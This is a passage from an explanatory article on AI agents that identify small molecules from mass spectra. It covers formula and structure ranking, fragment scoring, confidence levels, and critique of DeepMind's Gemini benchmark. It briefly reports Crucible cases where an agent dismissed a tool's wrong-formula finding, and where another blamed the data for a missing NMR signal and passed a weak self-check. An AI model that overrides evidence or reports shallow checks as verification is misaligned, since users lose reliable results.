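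In a hypothetical set of 1,000 spectra, only 100 come from compounds in the library. If the search correctly matches 90 of them but also accepts matches for 5% of the other 900, 45 of its 135 matches will be wrong, a false discovery rate of one in three. Real libraries do lack most of the compounds in many samples. An agent that accepted a wrong match at this stage might never consider the right compound.

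## From exact mass to formula to candidate structures

If no library spectrum matches well enough, the agent takes the longer route an analyst would, working out a formula from the precursor's mass and then listing candidate structures with that formula. If the formula is wrong, the list cannot include the right molecule.

### The adduct and the neutral mass

For an ion with a single charge, the calculation is one subtraction:

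neutral mass = m/z of the precursor − mass shift of the adduct

A molecule that has lost a proton, [M−H]−, has a shift of −1.0073 Da, which turns the subtraction into an addition. For caffeine's precursor, the sum works just as smoothly with the wrong adduct:

| Adduct assumed for the ion at m/z 195.0877 | Mass shift (Da) | Neutral mass (Da) |
|---|---|---|
| [M+H]+ | +1.0073 | 194.0804 |
| [M+NH4]+ | +18.0338 | 177.0539 |
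| [M+Na]+ | +22.9892 | 172.0985 |
| [M+K]+ | +38.9632 | 156.1245 |
| [M−H2O+H]+ | −17.0033 | 212.0910 |

Only the mass in the first row leads to caffeine. A program given any of the others will search for a different molecule without raising an error.

The water-loss reading in the last row is the hardest to rule out. If a molecule of C8H12N4O3 loses water in the ion source and picks up a proton, it becomes C8H11N4O2+, which is also the formula of protonated caffeine, so even a perfect mass measurement cannot separate the two readings. *FACET* (Che, Xu and Du, 2026) describes a new formula program that penalises water-loss adducts in such ties, on the grounds that an intact molecule is the more likely explanation. In the version trained on the most data, the penalty raised the share of correct formulas from 73.1% to 77.7%. A version trained on less data still made 594 errors in 2,194 spectra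 when it had to infer the adduct, and in 362 of those errors it had chosen the wrong adduct.

SIRIUS, the formula program in DeepMind's workflow, normally infers the adduct from the full scan. Without that scan, it scores every adduct interpretation of the same fragments equally. In the FACET tests, this left several formulas tied for first in 77% of spectra, and SIRIUS broke the ties by listing [M+H]+ first. A chemist who knows the adduct should therefore state it in the request.

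### Listing the possible formulas

Finding every formula with a given mass is like finding every set of coins that adds up to a given sum, and SIRIUS uses an algorithm designed for that problem. A simple version sets the number of atoms one element at a time. Caffeine's neutral mass has room for 0 to 16 carbon atoms. If the program tries eight, 98.08 Da remain, enough for up to seven nitrogens. If it then tries four nitrogens, at most two oxygens fit, and with two oxygens the remaining 10.078 Da can only be ten hydrogens. The program then goes back and tries the other branches, abandoning each one as soon as its atoms exceed the target mass.

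If the program considers only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen, oxygen, phosphorus and sulfur, ten combinations fit within 5 ppm:

| Formula | Mass error (ppm) | Rings and double bonds | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| C8H10N4O2 | 0 | 6 | |
| C8H18OS2 | −2.4 | 0 | isotope pattern or fragments |
| CH10N10S | +3.5 | 2 | element ratios |
| C4H13N5O2P | +1.6 | 1.5 | unpaired electron |
| H14N6O4S | −3.3 | −3 | valence |
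| H16N6O2P2 | +3.2 | −3 | valence |
| C2H16N3O5S | +3.5 | −3.5 | valence |
| C4H21NOPS2 | −0.8 | −4.5 | valence |
| H24N2OP2S2 | +0.8 | −9 | valence |
| CH27P5 | −1.5 | −9 | valence |

The third column comes from the usual number of bonds, or valence, of each element. For these six elements:

rings and double bonds = 1 + C − H/2 + (N + P)/2

Caffeine has two rings and four double bonds, for a total of six. A negative result means the formula has more hydrogen than the other atoms can hold in one molecule. This rule leaves four of the ten formulas.

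A half-number means that one electron has no partner, which is rare in a stable molecule, so most programs would remove C4H13N5O2P and keep the other three. But spectral libraries often record permanently charged molecules, such as some phospholipids, by the formula of the ion, which can have a half-number. Che and colleagues kept formulas with half-numbers because removing them would have excluded the recorded formulas of 172 of their 10,702 spectra.

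*Seven Golden Rules for heuristic filtering of molecular formulas* (Kind and Fiehn, 2007) bases the next filter on the proportions of elements in known compounds. *UHRMS Formula Assignment* gives numerical limits for the rules, including fewer than 3.1 hydrogens and fewer than 1.3 nitrogens per carbon. CH10N10S has ten of each for its one carbon, so it is ruled out and two formulas remain.

These limits describe known compounds. Kind and Fiehn found that 0.6% of the PubChem compounds they checked broke at least one rule. *Determining the parent and associated fragment formulae in mass spectrometry* reports that 2% of known compounds do, and that the rules are less accurate for truly novel compounds, which are often of most interest.

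C8H18OS2 passes all these tests, and its mass error of −2.4 ppm is well within the error of a good instrument, but the full scan can rule it out. About 4% of natural sulfur atoms are a heavier isotope, sulfur-34, so a molecule with two sulfurs would show a second peak, 2 Da higher, at about 9% of the main peak's height. For caffeine, that peak would be only about 1%.

The fragments lead to the same formula. A fragment can contain only atoms from the precursor, so its formula must fit inside the precursor's. C8H18OS2 has no nitrogen. Its closest possible fragment to caffeine's peak at m/z 110.0713 is C7H10O+, which is 12 ppm too heavy, and none of its possible fragments is within 0.01 of the peak at m/z 138.0662. C8H10N4O2 accounts for both peaks and is the only formula left.

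Larger molecules have far more possible formulas. In one of Che and colleagues' examples, a precursor at m/z 335.222 had 145 formulas that satisfied the valence rule, with a tolerance of 30 ppm and ten elements allowed. The number grew about 3.6-fold with every additional 100 Da, and above 800 Da the median spectrum had about 360,000. A narrower tolerance shortens the list but cannot always reduce it to one formula. For instance, replacing three nitrogens with C2H2O changes the mass by only 0.0013 Da, which is less than 2 ppm of an 800 Da molecule.

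### Ranking the formulas that remain

Programs rank the surviving formulas mainly by how well each one explains the fragments. SIRIUS builds a fragmentation tree for every candidate formula by assigning smaller formulas to the peaks and connecting them by neutral losses. Caffeine's precursor and its two fragments, for example, form a single chain. A formula scores well if its tree explains the spectrum through chemically plausible losses. SIRIUS also compares the isotope pattern if it has the full scan.

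BUDDY instead starts with possible formulas for a fragment and its matching neutral loss, then adds them together to propose a formula for the precursor. It also takes formulas from a built-in list of 4.19 million, and ranks the candidates with a model trained on known spectra.

MIST-CF assigns formulas to the peaks much as SIRIUS does, but scores the result with a neural network. Because this is slow, MIST-CF first cuts the list to 256 formulas and allows at most one atom of each halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine). It therefore could not find the correct formula for 87 test spectra from compounds with two or more atoms of the same halogen. FACET avoids the cut by processing the spectrum once with the DreaMS network, then scoring every possible formula with a much smaller network.

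Che and colleagues compared the programs on 2,194 test spectra from NPLIB1, a standard benchmark, and 295 spectra from CASMI 2022, a blind identification contest. The table shows the share of spectra for which each program ranked the correct formula first.

| Program | NPLIB1, adduct known | NPLIB1, adduct unknown | CASMI 2022, adduct known | CASMI 2022, adduct unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRIUS | 60% | 45% | 78% | 62% |
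| BUDDY | 74% | 30% | 79% | 41% |
| MIST-CF | 77% | 66% | 82% | 65% |
| FACET | 86% | 73% | 81% | 77% |

The NPLIB1 results probably overstate how well some of the programs perform. For almost two-thirds of its test spectra, the benchmark lists the precursor's theoretical m/z rather than a measured one. The right formula then has almost no mass error, so a program could find it without using the fragments. Ranking by mass error alone put the right formula first for 1,397 of 1,403 such spectra, but for only 127 of the 748 with a measured precursor m/z. On the spectra with a measured precursor m/z, FACET's lead over MIST-CF shrank from 9 percentage points to 5.

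CASMI is a fairer test because every program was given the same measured m/z. MIST-CF and FACET performed about equally well on it when the adduct was given. After additional training on NIST spectra, MIST-CF moved ahead, 88% to 85%, but FACET still had a clear lead when the adduct was unknown. SIRIUS was at a disadvantage on both datasets because neither included the full scans it needed for isotope patterns.

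Accuracy also depends on the adduct and the source of the spectra. Che, Du and Xu (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Formula and Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra*, tested SIRIUS and MIST-CF on two libraries. SIRIUS ranked the correct formula in its top five for 94% of protonated molecules in NIST's library, but only 73% of those in MoNA, whose spectra come from many laboratories. For molecules in NIST's library that had swapped a proton for two sodium ions, the figure was 18%. Retraining MIST-CF on NIST's spectra raised its accuracy for protonated molecules to 99% but lowered it from 85% to 16% for ions that had lost one water molecule.

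These results suggest that an agent using SIRIUS should keep more than one formula. On NPLIB1, with the adduct known, SIRIUS ranked the right formula first for 60% of spectra, in the top three for 78%, and in its list of 50 for 91%. Keeping three formulas instead of one would reduce the share of spectra for which the agent lacks the right formula from 40% to 22%, but the agent would have to compare more candidate structures.

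The settings matter for the formula in DeepMind's demonstration, C20H21ClN6O, because it contains chlorine. By default, SIRIUS includes chlorine in its search by mass only if the isotope pattern indicates it. Its second search, which builds formulas from the fragments as BUDDY does, doesn't have this restriction. Since one of the fragments in the demonstration lost hydrogen chloride, SIRIUS could have found the chlorine even without a full scan.

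### Retrieving structures with the right formula

The 845 structures that PubChem held for the formula in DeepMind's demonstration are not unusually many. In *MAD HATTER Correctly Annotates 98% of Small Molecule Tandem Mass Spectra*, Hoffmann, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) retrieved 244,483 candidates from PubChem for 127 spectra, an average of about 1,900 each. Even a small molecule's formula can match many structures. ChemSpider, the Royal Society of Chemistry's public database, returns 1,215 results for C7H8N4O2, the formula of theobromine, a stimulant in chocolate.

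A program can also search by mass without choosing a formula first. The search returns structures for every formula within the tolerance, so a search for caffeine at 5 ppm would also return any compounds with the formula C8H18OS2. This protects against choosing the wrong formula but makes the list longer.

The results need deduplicating because a database may have several entries for what is, to a mass spectrometer, the same structure. PubChem had 97.2 million compounds in January 2019, but Hoffmann and colleagues counted only 77.2 million distinct structures of up to 2,000 Da among them after ignoring spatial arrangement and leaving out entries made of separate parts. If a program kept the duplicates, they would all get the same fragment score, and one molecule could take several of the top places.

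Stereoisomers, which differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, are the easiest duplicates to merge. A program can group the entries by the first 14 characters of their InChIKeys and keep one from each group. Hoffmann and colleagues give the example of threose and erythrose, two sugars with the same connections between atoms. Each sugar has a left- and a right-handed form, and a program would merge all four forms into one candidate.

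Other duplicates differ in charge or in the position of a hydrogen atom that moves easily within the molecule. Asher and colleagues dealt with these by neutralising charges and choosing one standard form for each molecule with mobile hydrogens.

Salts cause a different problem. Caffeine hydrochloride separates in solution, so the instrument records protonated caffeine. But a search for caffeine's formula, C8H10N4O2, would miss the salt's database entry, because the formula listed there includes the hydrogen chloride. Software can solve this by removing the extra component from each salt before calculating the formula. Otherwise, a compound that the database lists only as a salt will never become a candidate.

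### Well-known compounds and rare ones

When one formula has hundreds of candidate structures, several may explain the fragments equally well. Programs can then favor compounds that appear often in papers or patents. For example, PubChemLite, a smaller database drawn from PubChem, lists 31,835 references for caffeine and nine for isocaffeine. If a spectrum from human blood fitted both molecules, caffeine would be the sensible first choice.

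The result depends heavily on what the program counts. Caffeine leads its isomer by about 3,500 to one in references, but by only 30,952 to 21,491 in patents. Neither count measures how much of a compound is likely to be in the sample. A new breakdown product of a common drug may be abundant in river water but have no references, so a ranking by references would put it below every better-known isomer.

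Hoffmann and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a parody. Their program, Mad Hatter, combined a serious score for how well a structure matches a spectrum with absurd facts from each compound's PubChem record, such as its melting point and the number of words in its description that start with "u". The 98% in the paper's title came from testing the program on its training data. When trained on separate data, a smaller version still ranked the right structure first for 76.4% of spectra, compared with 49.6% for the serious score alone.

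They then replaced the measured spectra with random numbers, and the program was still right 71.7% of the time. It could do this because the test compounds were reference standards, which tend to be well studied and so have fuller PubChem records than most of their isomers. A program that favours well-documented compounds will look accurate on such a test even if it hardly uses the spectrum, but it will do much worse on the obscure molecules that chemists most need help identifying.

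The choice of database can introduce the same preference. Google's *Gemini for Science* lists PubChem and ChEMBL among more than 30 life-science databases that Antigravity's plugins can access. ChEMBL focuses on bioactive molecules, so it would give a shorter list of candidates than PubChem and would suit a search for drugs in blood. It would be a poor choice for identifying compounds from an unstudied plant, because the right structure might not be on the list.

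杨's account of Mass Spec Skills does not mention reference or patent counts, but a language model may favour familiar compounds even without these counts. Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the peak list and formula for each of 100 compounds, without any tools. It identified 52% of the compounds that had at least 100 linked papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and only 2% of those with none. The two groups had similar masses, numbers of peaks, adducts and instruments. Specialist programs identified up to 32% of the compounds with no linked papers, so the spectra of those compounds contained useful information.

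The bias was much weaker when the model chose from a list. When a specialist program's candidates included the right structure, the model ranked it first for 93% to 97% of the well-documented compounds and 67% to 95% of the undocumented ones, depending on the program. A PubChem search also supplies a list, but it is often far longer, and a familiar name may stand out in it. A chemist can't remove what Gemini learned about caffeine during training the way they can remove reference counts from a program's score.

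## Checking a candidate against the measured fragments

Every structure returned by a formula search has the right mass, so the agent has to choose among them by other evidence, mainly the fragments. Programs such as MetFrag and MAGMa work out which pieces each candidate could break into, a method called in-silico fragmentation. NetEase doesn't give the agent's settings for these programs, so this section uses MetFrag's published method as an example.

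### Breaking a structure on the computer

The program first turns the structure into a graph, in which points stand for atoms and lines for bonds. It usually leaves out the hydrogens and notes how many each atom carries. Caffeine's graph has 14 atoms and 15 bonds. Ten of the bonds form two rings that share a bond, and the other five attach three methyl groups and two oxygens to the rings.

The program then deletes bonds to split the molecule into fragments. In caffeine, deleting a bond outside the rings splits off a methyl group or an oxygen. Deleting one ring bond only opens the ring and leaves every atom connected, so the program has to delete a second. Caffeine has 45 pairs of ring bonds, and deleting any one of 16 of those pairs splits the molecule in two. The program can break the pieces again to find smaller fragments, but the number of combinations grows quickly, so MetFrag stops after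 two rounds by default.

To calculate a fragment's m/z, the program adds up the masses of its atoms and allows for the charge. Two cuts in caffeine's six-membered ring release methyl isocyanate (CH3NCO), which consists of a nitrogen with its methyl group and the neighbouring carbon with its oxygen. The remaining atoms, C6H7N3O, weigh 137.0589 Da, so with the extra proton the fragment should appear at m/z 138.0662. One more cut releases carbon monoxide and leaves a fragment at m/z 110.0713. Caffeine's spectrum has peaks at both values, so the structure explains them.

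Hydrogens complicate the calculation because they often move from one piece to the other as a bond breaks. In DeepMind's demonstration, a fragment lost hydrogen chloride. Cutting the bond to the chlorine removes only the chlorine, at 34.9689 Da. The measured loss was about 35.977 Da, so a hydrogen must have left too. The program tries each fragment with a few hydrogens added or removed, each hydrogen changing the mass by 1.0078 Da, and accepts a match if the result falls within the mass tolerance.

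A match shows that a structure could have produced a peak, but it doesn't show which bonds broke. For example, three different pairs of cuts in caffeine's six-membered ring release a piece with the formula C2H3NO, and they can't be distinguished by mass. Some fragments form when an ion rearranges and makes new bonds, so a program that only breaks bonds may leave those peaks unexplained even for the correct structure.

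### Scoring the matches

The simplest scores are the share of peaks that a candidate explains and the share of the total intensity that those peaks make up. If a spectrum has peaks with intensities of 100, 20 and 5, a candidate that explains the first two explains 67% of the peaks but 96% of the intensity. The intensity score is often more useful because the weakest peaks are the most likely to be noise. But neither score distinguishes between candidates that explain the same peaks, as many did in DeepMind's demonstration.

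MetFrag also considers how easily each fragment could form. Ruttkies, Schymanski and colleagues (2016) give the formula in *MetFrag relaunched*:

score = Σ (m^1.84 × I^0.59 ÷ E^0.47)

The sum runs over the explained peaks. For each one, m is the relative mass, I is the relative intensity, and E is the total energy needed to break the bonds. The developers chose the exponents by testing the program on spectra of known compounds. Heavy fragments and tall peaks raise the score, while strong bonds lower it, because a fragment is less likely to form if strong bonds must break.

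The table shows this calculation for caffeine, using made-up intensities and typical bond energies of 305 kJ/mol for carbon–nitrogen bonds and 347 kJ/mol for carbon–carbon bonds. Mass is expressed as a fraction of the precursor's m/z.

| Peak | Relative mass | Relative intensity | Bonds broken | Energy (kJ/mol) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138.0662 | 0.708 | 1.0 | two C–N | 610 | 0.026 |
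| 110.0713 | 0.564 | 0.2 | one C–N, one C–C | 652 | 0.006 |

The lighter fragment needs only two cuts because the program can remove methyl isocyanate and carbon monoxide as a single piece. The total of 0.032 means little by itself. MetFrag divides every candidate's total by the highest one, so the best candidate always scores 1, even if it matches the spectrum poorly.

This formula doesn't penalize a candidate for predicted fragments that are missing from the spectrum. The program generates many fragments that never form in the instrument, so such a penalty would also lower the scores of correct structures. MAGMa uses a different score, which adds a penalty for each measured peak the candidate doesn't explain.

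### Why isocaffeine gets the same score

Isocaffeine has the same two rings as caffeine, but one methyl group sits on the other nitrogen of the five-membered ring. The six-membered ring is unchanged, so the same cuts release methyl isocyanate and carbon monoxide. They leave fragments with the same formulas, C6H8N3O+ and C5H8N3+, at the same m/z. The cuts also break the same kinds of bonds, so the MetFrag scores are equal.

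More peaks would not necessarily help distinguish the two molecules. In the molecular graph, their five-membered rings are mirror images, with the methyl group on the left nitrogen in one and on the right nitrogen in the other. All 16 pairs of ring cuts therefore give the same set of masses for both molecules. A fragment could reveal the methyl group's position only if the break ran through both rings, which takes at least three cuts, including one through the strong double bond that the rings share. Such fragments may be too scarce to measure.

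Peak heights could still differ between the two isomers, and spectrum simulators, which predict heights as well as masses, can sometimes use such differences to tell them apart. Otherwise the two candidates are tied, and the agent could prefer caffeine only because it is better known.

### What the language model adds

A fragmentation program applies the same rules to every molecule. A chemist also knows which reactions particular functional groups tend to undergo, and Gemini can use some of that knowledge in the comparison, as it did with the urea group in the demonstration.

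Missing fragments can also be evidence. A tert-butyl ester, for example, usually loses isobutene (C4H8, 56.0626 Da) easily. If a candidate contains that group and the spectrum has no peak for this loss, a chemist would doubt the structure, but MetFrag's score would not change. A missing peak is weaker evidence than one that is present, because the fragment may have broken up further at high collision energy or fallen below the noise cut-off. Anyone who relies on a missing peak should therefore also look for it in the raw spectrum.

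The model is probably most useful when several candidates have nearly equal scores. It can look for the one peak they explain differently and check whether each explanation makes chemical sense. But it can also invent a plausible argument for a structure it already favors, so a calculation needs to support its reasoning.

### An agent that overruled the scorer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, tested 14 language models on 1,078 chemistry tasks that require an agent to use scientific software. Gemini was not among them, but one case shows in detail how an agent can settle a near-tie. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to identify a compound from a ten-peak spectrum. It received the precursor's m/z of 600.2929, the adduct [M+H]+, the collision energy and the formula, C32H37N7O5. It had software to annotate peaks and fragment candidate structures, but no structure database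 to search.

To find its first candidate, the agent recalled dabigatran etexilate, a blood-thinning drug with the formula C34H41N7O5. The drug has two more carbons and four more hydrogens than the unknown. It contains an ethyl ester, and replacing that with a free acid removes exactly those atoms. The agent looked up the drug's structure to check its formula, then confirmed that the free-acid version had the same formula as the unknown.

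It next compared four isomers that differed in their side chains. The fragmentation tool matched the same seven of the ten peaks for each and gave all four a score of 0.842. When the agent allowed up to three broken bonds, the tool explained eight peaks for both leading candidates but slightly preferred the wrong one:

| Candidate | Score with up to three breaks |
|---|---|
| Free acid with a six-carbon (hexyl) chain | 0.8916 |
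| Ethyl ester with a four-carbon (butyl) chain | 0.9068 |

The agent used the peak at m/z 434.2205 to decide between the free acid and the butyl isomer. This peak is 166.0724 Da below the precursor, close to the mass of C8H10N2O2 (166.0742 Da), the side piece that the free acid would lose if the bond holding it broke. The butyl isomer carries its ethyl group on that piece, so the same break would remove C10H14N2O2 and leave a fragment near m/z 406.19. The tool could match the peak at 434 to the butyl isomer only by assuming unusual hydrogen shifts. After 18 tool calls, the agent correctly ranked the free acid first.

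Allowing more breaks can help the wrong candidate. The free acid has 47 bonds between atoms other than hydrogen, so there are 1,081 ways to break two of them and 16,215 ways to break three, before counting hydrogen shifts. Some of the resulting masses will match a peak by chance, which raises any score that adds up matches.

Two other peaks support the agent's choice. The tallest, at m/z 149.0710, fits the side piece after it has lost water, and another near 452.229 fits the rest of the molecule. Their masses add up to that of the precursor plus one proton, as expected if the same bond broke both times and the charge stayed on a different side each time. The peak at 149 alone would not have ruled out the ethyl ester, which could also produce it by losing ethanol.

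The case was easier than many real identifications because the agent had the correct formula and the unknown was a close relative of a well-known drug. The decisive peaks don't show whether the hexyl chain is straight or branched, since both forms have the same mass. The agent chose a straight chain based on what it knew about dabigatran etexilate.

Overruling a tool can also produce an error. In another *Crucible* task, an agent running on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next favoured a structure that a tool reported had the wrong molecular formula. The agent still ranked it first, calling it the "most plausible real compound", and put a candidate with the right formula second. Unlike the DeepSeek agent, which had a mass calculation to support its decision, the Qwen agent ignored one.

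DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest of the 14 models on identifying structures, but it got only 59% of the 150 tasks right. Sixty of the 150 tasks used tandem mass spectra, and the rest used other data such as nuclear magnetic resonance. Liu and colleagues found that the most common error in the analysis tasks was a structure with the correct formula but the wrong arrangement of atoms.

### What counts as confirmation

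EconoTimes describes DeepMind's accuracy figures as covering both identifying and verifying molecules. Verification here uses the same spectrum that led to the candidate, so it can rule out a structure that does not fit but adds no new measurement. Chemists confirm an identification by comparing the unknown with a pure sample of the proposed compound, called a reference standard.

The most widely used scale for reporting this difference comes from environmental chemistry. Schymanski, Jeon and colleagues (2014) proposed five levels in *Identifying Small Molecules via High Resolution Mass Spectrometry*:

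| Level | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed structure | A reference standard has the same precursor mass, fragments and retention time |
| 2a | Probable structure | The spectrum clearly matches one in a library or publication |
| 2b | Probable structure | Only one structure fits the diagnostic fragments and other information |
| 3 | Tentative candidates | The evidence fits several structures, such as isomers |
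| 4 | Molecular formula | Only one formula fits, but the structure is unknown |
| 5 | Exact mass | The mass is known, but no single formula stands out |

Mass Spec Skills can reach level 2a when a library spectrum matches clearly and no isomer would match equally well. Without a library spectrum, most results will be at level 3. DeepMind's demonstration belongs at level 3 because it ended with two likely isomers. A result could reach 2b if the fragments ruled out every alternative, including structures absent from PubChem, but that is hard to show. For a molecule that isn't in any database, the agent's predicted formula would reach level 4 if no other formula fit.

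A result can reach level 1 only if a laboratory buys or makes the proposed compound and measures it on the same instrument, with the same column and settings. The laboratory can also add some of this reference compound to the original sample. If the two compounds are the same, the existing chromatography peak should grow without splitting or developing a shoulder. Even then, an untested isomer could behave the same way, so Schymanski and colleagues recommend another, independent kind of measurement where possible.

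Celma, Sancho and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Target and Suspect Screening High-Resolution Mass Spectrometry Workflows in Environmental Analysis by Ion Mobility Separation*, proposed extending the scale to include evidence from how ions move through a gas. Many metabolomics researchers instead use a four-level scale published by the Metabolomics Standards Initiative in 2007. Its top level also requires a reference standard, but its level 3 means that only the class of compound is known. A report that gives a level should therefore name the scale.

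### Isomers that need another measurement

EconoTimes reports that mirror-image molecules and some other close isomers require a measurement beyond MS/MS to distinguish them. Retention time, ion mobility and nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) provide different information, so the choice depends on how the isomers differ.

Moving a methyl group can change a molecule's retention time even when the fragment masses stay the same. To tell whether an unknown is caffeine or isocaffeine, a laboratory could inject both pure compounds and see which one comes out at the same time as the unknown. This costs little if both compounds are for sale.

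A predicted retention time is a weaker substitute. In one *Crucible* task, an agent running on the model GLM-5.3 had to predict when indole-3-acrylic acid would leave a column, using measured times for 20 other compounds on the same system. The calibration tool's best model gave 3.06 minutes, while the best model the agent built gave 4.23. The agent settled on 3.9, and the measured time was 3.701. With errors of this size, a prediction can exclude a candidate that should appear minutes earlier or later, but it can't separate two isomers that come out a few seconds apart.

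Ion mobility measures an ion's size and shape. An electric field pulls ions through a gas, and compact ions usually travel faster than extended ones of the same mass and charge because they collide with fewer gas molecules. Software converts the travel time into a collision cross section, roughly the area the ion presents to the gas, which laboratories can compare with reference values. The separation takes milliseconds and fits between the chromatography and the mass measurement, so it can add information to every spectrum in a run. Patti (2025), in *Illuminating the Dark Multi-Omes*, presents ion mobility as a way to characterise signals that conventional methods leave unidentified. It helps less with isomers of almost the same shape, which may include caffeine and isocaffeine.

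NMR gives the most direct evidence of how atoms are connected. It records radio signals from nuclei such as hydrogen and carbon-13 in a strong magnetic field, and the frequency of each signal depends on the atoms nearby. Some experiments also show which hydrogens and carbons are two or three bonds apart, which would reveal which nitrogen in caffeine carries the methyl group. But NMR needs far more material than mass spectrometry, and the compound usually has to be fairly pure. Isolating enough of a scarce compound from a plant extract can take weeks.

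An agent can also misinterpret NMR data. In another *Crucible* case, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash worked out most of a molecule correctly but put a fluorine atom at the wrong position on a ring. The data lacked a signal that the proposed structure should have produced. The agent noticed this but blamed the data and kept its answer. It then ran a check that compared little more than atom counts, and the wrong structure passed.

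Mirror-image molecules have the same bonds, the same energies and the same shape apart from handedness, so their fragments are identical, as are their retention times, ion mobility and NMR spectra under ordinary conditions. To separate them, a laboratory needs something that is itself left- or right-handed, such as a chiral chromatography column, which holds one form longer than the other. In ion mobility or NMR, an additive of a single handedness can distinguish the two forms.

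Dextromethorphan, a common cough medicine, is the mirror image of levomethorphan, a strong opioid. An agent that reported either name from an MS/MS spectrum alone would be guessing the handedness. Isomers that differ in space without being mirror images, such as threose and erythrose, are often easier to tell apart because their physical properties differ, so an ordinary chromatography column may separate them.

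### What the chemist should examine

The chemist should first check the adduct and formula, since an error in either makes the later comparison pointless. The chemist can then look at the tallest peaks that the structure cannot explain, because one strong unexplained peak is a better reason for doubt than several weak ones near the noise level.

The explained peaks need checking as well. An annotation that requires one broken bond is more convincing than one that requires three and an unusual hydrogen shift. Mass errors also help, because a well-calibrated instrument tends to give similar errors for peaks of similar mass and intensity. In the dabigatran case, the tallest peak was less than 1 ppm from its theoretical value, while the decisive peak at m/z 434.2205 was about 4 ppm too heavy. Both would pass a 5 ppm tolerance, but a careful reviewer would look for formulas that fit the second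 peak better.

If the top two candidates explain the same peaks, the agent's report should identify the evidence that separates them, and the chemist should check whether that evidence comes from the spectrum or from general knowledge. The chemist should also look for obvious isomers that the agent never tested, such as a branched version of a straight chain.

If the agent overruled a program, the reviewer should repeat the calculation behind that decision. The subtraction that decided the dabigatran case takes a few seconds to check. A claim that a structure is more plausible deserves much less weight if no peak or mass supports it.

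How much more evidence a candidate needs depends on how the result will be used. A tentative structure may be enough to decide which of several hundred plant compounds to isolate first, but a laboratory that reports a drug in a patient's blood or a pollutant in drinking water would need a reference standard.

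## DeepMind's test on 100 spectra

To measure how often the agent names the right molecule, DeepMind took 100 spectra of known compounds from a public collection and had three Gemini models try to identify the molecule behind each one. With the skills installed, all three were right about 97% of the time. The value of that result depends on whether the agent worked out the structures from the fragments or found them in a library.

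### The test set

The spectra came from the Enamine REAL MS/MS collection, which MoNA hosts. REAL is a catalogue of compounds that Enamine, a chemical supplier, can make to order. BioSolveIT's *Enamine’s REAL Space September 2025 Update* (2025) puts the catalogue at more than 83 billion drug-like compounds, derived by combining 192,487 reagents and building blocks through 172 reactions. Nearly all of them exist only as catalogue entries.

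EconoTimes reports that DeepMind confirmed that every compound in the test had an entry in PubChem. Even if all of PubChem's roughly 100 million compounds were in the REAL catalogue, they would make up only about one in 830 of its compounds, so the agent could not have retrieved the structure of a typical REAL compound from PubChem. DeepMind also left out recordings with too few useful fragments. Both choices make sense for testing whether the agent can find a known compound, but they make the task easier than identifying whatever an instrument records.

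DeepMind tested each spectrum three times. An answer had to match the correct structure exactly, and any run that lasted more than an hour counted as a failure. DeepMind excluded temporary infrastructure and quota errors. This is fair when comparing models because they have nothing to do with chemistry, but a chemist with thousands of spectra would still run into them. EconoTimes does not report how many errors DeepMind excluded.

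### Results

DeepMind ran each model under three conditions: with only the peak list, with internet access, and with both internet access and the skills. The table shows the share of correct answers. The last column compares how much text each model generated per attempt in the two conditions with internet access.

| Model | No internet or skills | Internet only | Internet and skills | Reduction in generated tokens with the skills |
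|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | below 4% | below 25% | about 97% | nearly fourfold |
| Gemini 4 Argon | below 4% | about 67% to 75% | about 97% | half |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | below 4% | about 67% to 75% | about 97% | nearly one-fifth |

The models scored low without internet access or skills, so they probably had not memorised the answers. MoNA's spectra are public and may have been in Gemini's training data, but a model that had memorised them would have identified more than a few compounds. The scores also fit the result from Asher and colleagues, whose language model without tools identified only 2% of compounds with no linked papers. Most made-to-order compounds probably have no linked papers either.

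### Why the smallest model could beat the larger ones

With the skills, Flash did better than Argon or Carbon did with internet access alone. 网易 reports that the models without the skills tended to make mistakes when searching for spectra and processing data. Such a model has to find a suitable library, learn how to query it, write code to clean the spectrum and choose a mass tolerance. The skills can prevent many of these mistakes because they provide written procedures and tested code for much of this work.

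Small error rates add up over a long task. If an identification takes six steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish correctly in only 26% of runs. At 95% per step, it will finish correctly in 74% of runs, and at 99.5%, in 97%. These step rates are invented, but the three results are close to those of Flash with internet access alone, the larger models with internet access alone, and all three models with the skills, respectively. Larger models are probably better at improvising steps, but this matters less with the skills because they leave little to improvise.

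The token figures are consistent with this explanation. Compared with internet access alone, the skills cut the number of tokens generated per attempt by just under 75% for Flash, 50% for Argon and just under 20% for Carbon, probably because the models no longer had to write and repair their own programs. Flash saved the most, and it had also made the most errors without the skills. These figures cover only the text that a model writes. A model with the skills also has to read their instructions, and providers usually charge for that text too, so the cost of a run may fall by a smaller percentage.

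The one-hour limit may account for some of the gap in accuracy. If Flash often ran out of time without the skills, its low score would be partly due to slowness rather than errors in chemistry. EconoTimes does not report timeouts separately from wrong answers.

The skills gave the models written instructions, ready-made scripts and a set of specialist programs all at once, so the test cannot show how much each contributed. DeepMind could have measured the value of the instructions by giving the models the same programs without the instructions. It could also have run the programs in a fixed order with no language model. If a short script that cleaned each spectrum and took the best library match also scored 97%, Gemini would have added convenience on this test but no accuracy. 网易, IT之家 and EconoTimes mention neither comparison.

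### Whether the agent could look up the answers

The test spectra came from MoNA, which the skills also search. 网易 points out that the test compounds already had public reference spectra, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can retrieve, identify and verify known molecules. Neither 网易, IT之家 nor EconoTimes reports whether DeepMind hid those spectra from the agent during the test.

If DeepMind let the agent search all of MoNA, the agent could have found the same spectrum it was trying to identify. That perfect match would put the right compound at or near the top of the results without any reasoning about fragments, so the 97% would measure how reliably the agent can run a library search.

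DeepMind may instead have removed the test spectra but left other spectra of the same compounds, perhaps recorded at a different collision energy. The agent would then have done the same task as an ordinary laboratory library search, with the unusual advantage that every compound was in the library, and a score of 97% would mean that it does this task well.

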